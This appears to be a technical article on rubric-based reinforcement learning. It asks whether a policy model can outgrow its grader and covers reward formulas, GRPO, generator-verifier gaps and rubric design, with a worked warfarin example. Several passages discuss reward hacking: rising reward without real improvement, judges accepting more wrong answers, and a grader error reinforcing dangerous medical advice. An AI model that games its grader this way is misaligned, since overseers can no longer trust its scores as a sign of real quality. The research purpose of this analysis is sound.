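# Whether a policy trained on rubric rewards can surpass its grader model

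## What a rubric grader does and what surpassing it would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. With language models, it has worked best where a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known result or running tests on a piece of code. There is no such test for a doctor's advice to a patient or a chemist's explanation. Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a checklist instead. An expert or a language model writes down what a good answer to a particular question should contain and avoid, and a language model then checks each answer against the list.

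Training with rubric rewards involves two models. The policy is the model being trained, and it writes the answers. The grader, which papers also call the judge or the verifier, checks those answers and normally stays fixed throughout training. It checks them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria weighted by importance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly. In the finest-grained kind, which the paper calls atomic, the grader marks each criterion yes or no, judging whether an answer does something but not how well. Training rubrics in medicine and science are usually of this kind.

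### One round of training

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the grader was OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. In one version of the method, the grader judged each answer on each criterion separately, and a formula added up the verdicts. In another, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so separate verdicts come to about 120 per question. The medical data set has some 20,000 questions, and at that volume a cheaper grader is tempting even when a better one exists.

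The formula that turns verdicts into a score, the training reward, has a few variants. A common one, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Good features have positive weights. Faults have negative weights, so "meeting" such a criterion costs points. Only the positive weights count in the denominator, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives the reason: the best an answer can do about a fault is to avoid it, which adds nothing to the numerator, so the positive weights alone make up the highest possible total. A perfect answer scores 1, and a bad enough one falls below zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement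 Learning*, instead give an answer credit for each fault it avoids and divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs dropped, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The scores then have to change the policy. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

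$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, which is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. The update makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The same advantage applies to every token (a word or a piece of one) in the answer. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. A grader that adds 0.2 to every score therefore does not affect the update.

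### A worked example

Suppose a user asks the policy, "My father is 70 and takes warfarin. Can he take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Warfarin helps prevent blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it makes bleeding more likely. The policy writes two answers.

Answer A: "He should avoid ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual first choice."

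Answer B: "Ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely with warfarin, but a low dose for a few days is safe. There are other painkillers too. Check with his pharmacist before he starts."

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | met | met |
| Names paracetamol as a safer first choice | +3 | met | not met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +2 | not met | met |
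| States that a low dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −4 | not met | met |

The positive weights add up to 10. Answer A scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8, and answer B scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. The group's mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1. The update makes A more probable and B less probable.

The formula of Mahmoud and colleagues would give scores of 12/14 and 7/14, or 0.86 and 0.5. For any one prompt, this formula only stretches and shifts the other formula's scores. GRPO's subtraction and division undo both changes, so the advantages are the same.

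This update strengthens the whole of answer A, although A never tells the father to see a pharmacist. The policy will learn to give that advice only if another answer in a group includes it along with the rest and scores higher than A. The effect of A's 0.8 also depends on the other scores in its group. If the fifteen other answers averaged 0.95, the update would make A less likely.

The example also shows how much the outcome depends on single verdicts. If the grader overlooks B's false reassurance, B rises to 0.7, but A still scores higher. If the grader also accepts "other painkillers" as naming paracetamol, B gets a perfect 1.0 and the policy learns to give the dangerous answer.

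### Three things "surpassing" can mean

A claim that a policy has surpassed its grader can be any of these:

1. The policy's answers are better than those the grader would write to the same questions.
2. The policy goes on improving beyond the point where the grader can tell a good answer from a better one.
3. The policy becomes a better judge of answers than the grader.

The least demanding way for a policy to surpass its grader is to write better answers than the grader would. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from training runs in which a frozen copy of the policy does the grading. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the grader is the initial Qwen-3-30B model, held fixed, which scores each answer by the share of rubric items it satisfies, minus a penalty for breaking the format. Because the grader and the starting policy are the same network, any real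 improvement on the starting policy is also an improvement on the grader. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction in this way, with the frozen copy comparing two stories at a time on one criterion. In human evaluations, the trained policy had a win rate of 70.5% against the model it started from, so a policy can write better answers than its grader, at least when a small model is writing stories. When the grader is a different and larger model, as when GPT-4o-mini grades Qwen2.5-7B, improvement over the starting policy doesn't show this, because the policy may have become much better and still write worse answers than its grader would.

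Whether a policy surpasses its grader also depends on how many attempts the grader gets. A model that writes 32 answers and picks among them usually does better than a model that writes one, so a policy can beat the grader's single attempt and still fall short of the answer the grader would pick from 32. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found roughly this with short factual questions. The trained models learned to do in one attempt what the untrained versions could already do by sampling 32 answers, taking a vote and declining to answer where the samples disagreed. This saves computation, but it is probably not what a reader would take "better than the grader" to mean.

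A much stronger claim is that the policy can keep improving after the grader can no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. The training reward cannot be evidence for this, because it comes from that grader. The evidence has to come from human experts or from a reference grader, which is a stronger model or panel that takes no part in the training. It is also unclear what would drive this improvement. The policy might learn a habit, such as checking for drug interactions, on questions where the grader can still tell answers apart, and then apply it to questions where the grader cannot.

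Judging is a separate skill from answering, and the training loop does not target it directly. To test whether the policy judges better than the grader, one would give both the same answers and criteria and compare their verdicts with those of experts. This matters to someone who wants to use the trained policy as the next grader. For someone choosing a grader to train against, the question of surpassing it is mainly about how good the policy's answers are and how much further they can improve.

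### The argument for a ceiling

The simple argument that a policy cannot surpass its grader is that it cannot learn what the grader does not know. If the grader cannot work out the right dose of a drug, its scores contain no information about that dose, so a policy that learns only from those scores cannot learn it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) states a version of this for models that grade themselves, saying that the value of a model's self-evaluation is bounded by its own capability. Wolfe also notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that LLM judges are known to struggle to evaluate answers to prompts they cannot solve themselves.

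The argument would be sound if the policy learned by copying, because a student who imitates a teacher's worked solutions needs a teacher who can produce them. In the loop above, however, the policy writes every answer and the grader only evaluates them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) draws this contrast with a human as the grader. To evaluate a task, a person only has to recognise a good outcome, but to demonstrate it they must already be able to do it nearly optimally, and demonstrations do not usually lead to performance far above human level. If good outcomes are easier to recognise than to produce, people can train systems on tasks that they could not do themselves.

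Leike and colleagues assumed that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but they gave exceptions. For a yes-or-no question, picking out the right answer is no easier than giving it. If the question also asks for an explanation, judging is usually easier again, because an explanation is easier to check than to write. The size of this advantage for a given model (the generator-verifier gap) is worth measuring before training.

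Sorting can take a policy further than it might seem, because the policy's answers improve during training. An answer that is a lucky hit early on can be ordinary a few hundred updates later, and the next lucky hits start from there. But Yue and Vance point out that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives. In 814 training runs on short factual questions, they tried graders that had the correct answers, and also Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model than the policies. The grader's knowledge accounted for about one additional corrected answer per hundred new questions. This undermines the simple argument, because if a knowledgeable grader passes on so few facts, a grader's ignorance of facts cannot be what holds the policy back. The result may not carry over in full to long answers. A policy either remembers the capital of a country or does not, whereas medical advice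 has many parts that it can get right in one attempt and wrong in the next, so a grader has more variation to select from. The training was also short, at 120 steps, and a penalty kept the policies close to where they began.

The other reason the simple argument does not carry over is that the rubric supplies knowledge the grader may lack. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. One criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A grader can check whether the answer includes that recommendation without knowing how to treat acidosis. The knowledge came from a reference answer, which a stronger model turned into criteria, so "what the teacher knows" has to include whatever experts or stronger models put into the rubric.

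### The ceiling that remains

The remaining limit is the grader's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says flatly that a model cannot climb above its judge's ability to discriminate, and works out a simple case. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to one question follows a bell curve, and the grader's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality. Picking the top-scored answer out of $N$ then improves quality, on average, by $\rho$ times as much as picking with a perfect grader. With 16 answers, a perfect grader picks one about 1.77 standard deviations better than average, while a grader with a correlation of 0.5 picks one about 0.88 better. The paper's simulation matches the formula even at $N$ = 4,096.

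If $\rho$ stayed fixed above zero, a mediocre grader would only slow improvement, and there would be no ceiling. But $\rho$ tends to fall during training. As the policy moves towards answers that score well, the obvious faults disappear, and the remaining differences in score come from fine differences in quality and the grader's own mistakes. The policy reaches its ceiling when the grader's ranking of its current answers no longer tracks their quality. The training reward may well keep rising after that (reward hacking), but the answers stop improving.

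Ties are a blunter form of the same limit. If every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with a test of success, a judge score that is constant within the group adds nothing to the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties within groups became rarer in all eight of their settings. The trained policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts. That is a modest majority, but it fits the idea that a grader has to separate answers as well as be right on average.

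There is limited direct evidence that discrimination sets the limit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policy models on school mathematics against several frozen judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the 12 combinations. Judges that were better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69), but with only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's discrimination from that of the capability gap between judge and policy. There was also little accuracy to gain, since even with the true answers as the reward, the larger policy gained only 0.054 and the smaller one nothing detectable.

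Both the grader and the rubric limit what the reward can measure. Suppose a third answer to the warfarin question repeats answer A word for word, then adds that the father can take as many turmeric capsules as he likes. The capsules may themselves make bleeding more likely, but no criterion mentions turmeric, so even the best grader would give this answer 0.8, the same score as A.

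## Measuring whether judging is easier than generating

One way to find out whether a model judges better than it writes is to let it choose among its own answers. The model answers a question N times and picks one. If its picks are better on average than its single attempts, it can recognise quality that it does not reliably produce. Motwani and colleagues define the generator-verifier gap in these terms:

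$$\text{gap}_N = V_N - G$$

Here $G$ is the expected quality of a single answer, and $V_N$ is the expected quality of the answer the model picks from $N$ answers. The model has a gap if $V_N > G$ for some $N$. "Quality" means true quality, which nobody can observe directly, so every measurement of the gap uses a proxy.

Motwani's group tested for a gap between judging and generating in short fiction with two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, a model wrote N stories, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. The group used judgments from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a proxy for true quality. By this measure, the kept stories beat single-draw stories more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. The win rate rose with N and was higher for the 8B model than for the 4B model at every N.

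This shows only that the small models agree with GPT-5.2 about stories more often than chance. Language models could share a bias that human readers don't have, such as a preference for ornate prose, and the test would count that as a gap. People also preferred the trained 4B model's stories, so a shared bias is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The definition also works when the judge is a different model from the writer, which is the usual case in rubric training. For N = 2, the gap is then a product of two factors:

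$$\text{gap}_2 = \mu\,\nu$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The second, $\nu$, is the grader's chance of preferring the better answer minus one half, averaged so that pairs with larger differences in quality count more. Suppose half of a policy's answers have quality 0.4 and half have quality 0.8. Two answers differ half the time, by 0.4, so $\mu$ is 0.2. If the grader prefers the better answer 75% of the time, $\nu$ is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 0.1. The gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader, and even an excellent grader has no gap with a policy whose answers all have the same quality.

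Motwani and colleagues prove that if the reward is an answer's win rate against the policy's other answers, a small idealised update raises expected quality by about $\frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{gap}_2$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the update. If the gap is positive, the first update therefore improves expected quality. The proof covers only small updates, and each later update needs the gap to be positive for the policy at that point.

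### Where checking is easier

Complexity theory has the clearest cases where judging seems easier than generating. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route takes a single pass along it, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

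Anyone who can check answers can in principle also generate them, by proposing candidates until one passes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) compares the two abilities for questions with exactly one right answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check any other by comparing the two, but finding it by checking alone may require going through exponentially many candidates.

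The number of generator calls needed to find an acceptable answer depends on whether the checker can assess partial answers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) considers a task in which only one string of D binary digits is acceptable and the generator picks every digit by a coin toss. If the checker can assess only complete strings, success takes $2^D \times D$ calls on average, or about 21 million for 20 digits. If the checker can tell after each digit whether the string can still succeed, the average falls to $2D$ calls, or 40. A rubric offers some of this advantage, because an answer earns credit for each criterion it meets even when the rest of it is poor. But the policy still has to produce each good feature at least occasionally. If it generates 16 answers to a question, a feature that occurs once in a million answers will almost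 never appear among them.

A model can be good at judging solutions that it cannot generate. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on pairs of routes through a graph, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. They scored each route by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the original. These scores ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model never generated a correct route, even for graphs in its training data.

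An accompanying theorem explains how this is possible. To rank correct routes above incorrect ones, the model only has to raise the probability of correct routes by a constant factor. If it starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct route, tripling that chance can be enough to make it a good judge, even though it will still almost never write a correct route itself.

This model judges routes far better than it writes them, but its gap under the best-of-N definition is zero for any practical N because its answers never include a correct route to pick. Being much more accurate at judging than at writing therefore does not guarantee that training on the judgments will help. Yue and Vance's factual questions, where even a far more knowledgeable grader transferred few facts, may be a milder case of the same problem.

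### Where judging is harder

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), from practical experience, that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to the general form of this intuition in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that the intuition comes from thinking about NP problems, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

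Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Generating one is trivial, since the program can just print "hello" and end. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

The counterexample depends on a question having many acceptable answers, some obvious and some very hard to assess. Open-ended expert questions are often like this. For example, a model can easily write safe, conventional advice for a mild headache, but deciding whether an unusual combination of treatments is also safe is much harder. The argument that a generator can always check an answer by comparing it with its own also fails here, because a different answer may still be right.

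A judge can avoid hard cases by rejecting them. For example, a judge of programs could accept only those without loops or other forms of repetition, which would exclude many good programs but admit no bad ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what it takes to learn a judge that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution. Learning such a judge can take many more examples when it must also accept the full variety of good answers. If each problem has only a few standard solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate judges. If there may be many correct solutions, the learner sees one at random, and the judge must accept most of them, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

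Christiano's claim is about the work that people usually do and Wentworth's is about all possible problems, so the two are compatible. Christiano's claim applies only partly to a grader model, because checking in research and development often means building the device or running the experiment, whereas a rubric grader usually just reads the answer. For example, a grader can't establish that a medical treatment works by reading a recommendation for it, as a trial could.

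Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can also make judging look easier than it is. Balcan and colleagues point out that a verifier that is accurate on random solutions loses its guarantee when a generator keeps revising until something passes. The generator gets many tries, and its later solutions may not resemble those the verifier learned from. Even if the solutions stay similar, most of the accepted ones can be wrong when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly once in a thousand attempts, and a judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. The judge is 99% accurate, but about ten of every eleven answers it accepts are wrong.

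### Evidence from language models

Results from language models differ by task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging and generating: factual gaps, where a model recognises a fact it cannot recall; computational gaps, as with Hamiltonian cycles, which are easier to check than to find; and aesthetic gaps, as with fiction. A long medical answer can involve all three, because the model has to recall a dose, work out how it applies to a patient and explain it clearly.

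Their own experiments used 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, so that the models could not have seen them before. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could tell a true statement of it from a false one. Every model learned to verify the facts before it learned to generate them. The gap tended to close as the models saw the facts more often, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, kept a gap throughout. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

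The judging ability that survived was sometimes flawed. When the researchers trained the models on a changed answer to a factual question, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. A grader that has learned a revised medical guideline might similarly accept both the current dose and the one it replaced, unless the rubric named the current dose.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, which they tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These facts vary in how much people write about them. The models could neither state nor verify the least-covered facts. They could verify but not state facts with somewhat more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right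 score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025), reported no useful gap between judging and generating on factual trivia, even for models that gained from checking their own answers in mathematics. The two findings may be compatible. If a test consists mostly of facts that a model knows well or not at all, it has few questions where the model can recognise an answer it cannot recall. The studies also used different kinds of wrong answers. A model can reject a score that someone else has altered more easily than a mistake it finds plausible itself, and only the second ability matters for selecting among a policy's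 answers.

When judging answers about which song held a given chart position in a given week, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A competent policy's errors are probably more often near misses like these than random mistakes.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) presents evidence in the other direction. Models often matched or outperformed people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing between answers and at answering questions about the models' own outputs. The comparison is with people, not with the models' own single attempts, so it does not show that the models' gap is negative in the best-of-N sense. For people, it is fairly safe to infer that someone who writes at an expert's level can also judge at that level, but these results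 undermine that inference for models. Good answers from a model are therefore not enough reason to choose it as a grader.

How well a model judges also depends on the information it is given. Chandak and colleagues had models grade another model's answers to hard competition mathematics and compared the grades with a rule-based check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when judging correctness unaided and 0.98 when given the correct answer to compare against. With the correct answer, even a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. A rubric criterion that names the expected dose similarly lets the grader judge by comparison, while one that asks for "sound clinical reasoning" leaves it close to judging unaided. The gap between judging and generating may therefore be much smaller when measured without the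 rubric than it is in training, where the grader has the rubric.

### How far selection can carry a policy

The bell-curve formula from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* rests on regression to the mean. If scores and quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's answers to a question, an answer whose score lies $z$ standard deviations above average is, on average, only $\rho\sigma z$ above average in quality, because part of its high score is luck. The gain from picking the top-scored answer is therefore

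$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,E[\max{}_N]$$

where $E[\max_N]$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.42 for N = 8 and 1.77 for N = 16. In units of $\sigma$, the gains are:

| Correlation | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

Improving the grader often helps more than drawing extra samples. With a group of four answers, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a larger gain than doubling the group to eight.

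To see whether selection can take a policy past its grader, suppose the grader model writes answers one standard deviation better than the policy's, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.5. The policy writes eight answers to each question, the grader picks one, and training makes the policy's typical answer as good as the picks. The first round improves the policy by 0.71 standard deviations, which leaves it behind the grader. A second round with the same correlation brings the total gain to 1.42, so the policy now writes better answers than the grader.

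The result depends on how well the correlation holds up in the second round. If it falls to 0.2 after the first, the second round adds only 0.28, which brings the total to just over 0.99 and leaves the policy slightly below the grader. The gain also depends on the spread of the answers, which selection reduces. If the policy exactly reproduced the answers picked in the first round, $\sigma$ would shrink by about 8%. With the correlation still at 0.5, the second round would then add about 0.65 instead of 0.71.

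Two rounds are also too few if the grader is allowed to write eight answers and pick one. With the same spread and the same correlation of 0.5, the answers it picks average 1.71 standard deviations above the policy's starting point.

This analysis idealises reinforcement learning. GRPO makes many small updates and does not retrain the policy on the best answer in each group. The policy may not learn to produce the better answers that get selected, or may do so only on the training questions. Real scores are also not normally distributed. A rubric with seven criteria allows only a limited number of scores, and the grader can't choose among answers that tie for the top. The formula is most useful for checking whether a plan is plausible. For example, a plan is implausible if the correlation is 0.1 and the grader is two standard deviations ahead.

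### Measuring the gap before training

The measurement requires a sample of prompts from the task, the untrained policy, the candidate grader and a trusted set of quality scores. Sampling 16 answers to each of 150 prompts gives 2,400 answers. With 7.5 criteria per prompt, as in the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, the grader has to give 18,000 verdicts. One training pass through their 20,000 medical questions would take about 2.4 million verdicts, so the test takes little compute compared with the training run.

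The answers used to test the grader should come from the policy, with the sampling settings planned for training. Ready-made sets of right and wrong answers can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge where guessing would give 10%. Wrong options evidently look different from right ones, and a grader may use those differences instead of judging the content.

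The candidate grader then scores every answer with the same rubric and instructions that training will use. Separately, experts or a reference grader score the same answers for quality. They should judge the whole answer, not just the rubric items, or the test will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. A reference grader from another company is useful but not fully independent. On questions about share prices, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. If the budget covers only a few expert scores, it makes sense to use them to check the reference grader.

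For each prompt, the practitioner takes the reference score of the answer the candidate grader ranks highest, breaking ties at random, and subtracts the average reference score of all the answers. The gap is the average of this difference over prompts. Repeating the calculation with random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 answers shows how the gap grows with the number of answers, N. Suppose the policy's answers average 0.50 on the reference scale, with a standard deviation of 0.12 within prompts, and the grader's picks from eight answers average 0.58. The gap is then 0.08. Under the normal model, a perfect grader would achieve a gap of about 0.17 (1.42 × 0.12), so the effective correlation is about 0.47 (0.08 / 0.17).

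The spread and the correlation must be measured within each prompt. A grader that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.3 to every answer to a hard one may correlate well with quality over the whole sample. But its scores are tied within every question, so the policy would learn nothing from them. For the same reason, accuracy alone is a poor measure. If a policy is right 10% of the time, a grader that rejects every answer is 90% accurate but has no gap.

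The grader model should also answer the same prompts, first with single answers and then with best-of-N, and the reference should score these answers with the models' identities hidden. If the grader's single answers average 0.62 in the example, they score one standard deviation above the policy's, and the policy would have to improve by more than that to surpass the grader in the weakest sense.

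The reference scores help to show why a gap is close to zero. If they barely differ among the 16 answers to a question, the answers are too similar in quality for any grader to select usefully among them, and a different starting policy or easier questions may help. If the reference scores differ clearly but the candidate grader's scores don't reflect those differences, the problem is in the grader or the rubric. To estimate how much better the best available answer is, one set of reference scores should be used to pick it and a second, independent set to rate it. Otherwise the estimate will be too high, because picking the top-scoring answer favors answers that the reference happened to overrate.

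Sampling error is the last thing to check. If the difference between the grader's pick and the average answer has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, then 150 prompts give a standard error of about 0.012, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.08 but not one of 0.02. The results should also be split by type of question, because a grader can have a clear gap on explanations and none on drug doses, and the average would hide that difference. The measurement applies only to answers the policy writes before training, so the prompts should stay out of the training set to allow the same test on later versions of the policy.

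## Writing criteria the grader can check

If the gap between judging and answering is small, the rubric is often the easiest thing to change, because an author writes it once, while the grader has to run on every answer throughout training. Rubrics are meant to help the grader tell good answers from bad ones by splitting one large judgment into separate criteria (decomposition), without making the policy's task easier. This could work in three ways: each question is smaller, the criteria contain facts that the grader would not have recalled, and mistakes on different criteria partly cancel.

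### Smaller questions

A grader that gives a long medical answer a single score out of ten has to decide what matters, check each point and weigh the results. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that only a strong judge can do this reliably, whereas judging a single criterion is simpler.

Specific criteria also help different graders score answers consistently. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, judge models at first rated answers on a few abstract qualities, and the rank correlation between judges was 0.35. With a fixed checklist for each question, it rose to 0.82. However, judges that agree can still share a mistake, and the benchmark has no comparison with human experts yet.

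Splitting a judgment does not always make it more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that assessed an answer as a whole with judges that first broke it into separate claims. On QAMPARI, a data set of questions with long lists of answers, the judges that assessed whole answers were 1.75 to 7 points more accurate. On another data set, every judge was at least as accurate when it broke up the answer. The judges had to do the splitting themselves, which gives them more chances to make mistakes on a long list, whereas the author of a rubric does it in advance.

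### Facts in the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their medical rubrics to make every criterion one that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. One of their sample criteria names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. The grader only has to check whether this appears in the answer, as with the bicarbonate dose in the acidosis rubric.

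*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) set similar rules for the 182 professionals who wrote its law and finance rubrics. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to score it, and be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict.

The content of the criteria seems to matter much more than whether they are formatted as a checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested this on a set of correct and flawed reports. With six handwritten checks, the judge passed about 96% of the correct reports when the checks were a yes-or-no list, 98% when they were a single paragraph, and 96% when it scored each check from 1 to 5. It caught every flaw in all three formats. With twelve automatically generated checks, it also caught every flaw but passed no more than 8.3% of the correct reports in any format. Changing the judge model made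 little difference to either result. With no criteria at all, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had left out a finding, because it had no instruction to check for completeness.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, the grader judges each one correctly 85% of the time, and an answer meets all eight. Each verdict is 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 with probability 0.15, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}$, or about 0.36. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total score is

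$$\frac{0.357}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.13$$

If they are fully correlated, so that the grader gets all eight verdicts right or all eight wrong, it stays at 0.36.

Whether the grader's errors are independent or correlated affects which answers the training reinforces. Suppose one answer meets all eight criteria and another meets only four. With independent errors, the complete answer scores lower than the half-complete one about 1% of the time and ties with it another 4%. With fully correlated errors, the complete answer scores zero and loses 15% of the time.

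Real graders fall somewhere between these extremes. With $M$ equal criteria and a correlation of $c$ between the errors on any two of them, the standard deviation of the score is

$$0.357\sqrt{\frac{1}{M} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)c}$$

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve models that scored essays, meaning how much a model's judgment of one trait affected its scores for others. The leftover correlation between traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If errors on rubric criteria had a correlation of 0.26, the standard deviation in the example would be 0.21, and eight criteria would reduce error less than three independent ones would. Adding more criteria could not bring the standard deviation below 0.18. The comparison is rough, because the essay figures depend heavily on how one calibrates the raters, and essay traits probably overlap more than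 named medical facts do.

Some design choices can lower the correlation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) grades each criterion in a separate call, so that one verdict cannot influence the next. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) recommends asking several narrow questions about the same thing, since a grader that misreads one is unlikely to misread them all. This helps with ambiguous phrasing, but not if the grader misunderstands a term that all the questions use.

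Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, express this as an effective number of criteria:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The six positive criteria in Gunjal's acidosis rubric have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, so they average out the grader's random errors as well as 5.5 equally weighted criteria would. A rubric with one criterion of weight 10 and seven of weight 1 is equivalent to only 2.7, and its score depends mostly on whether the grader judges the heaviest criterion correctly. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

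### Rubrics against a single mark

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several different rewards and compared the resulting policies. They tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
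| Model-written rubric, author had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, author had a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

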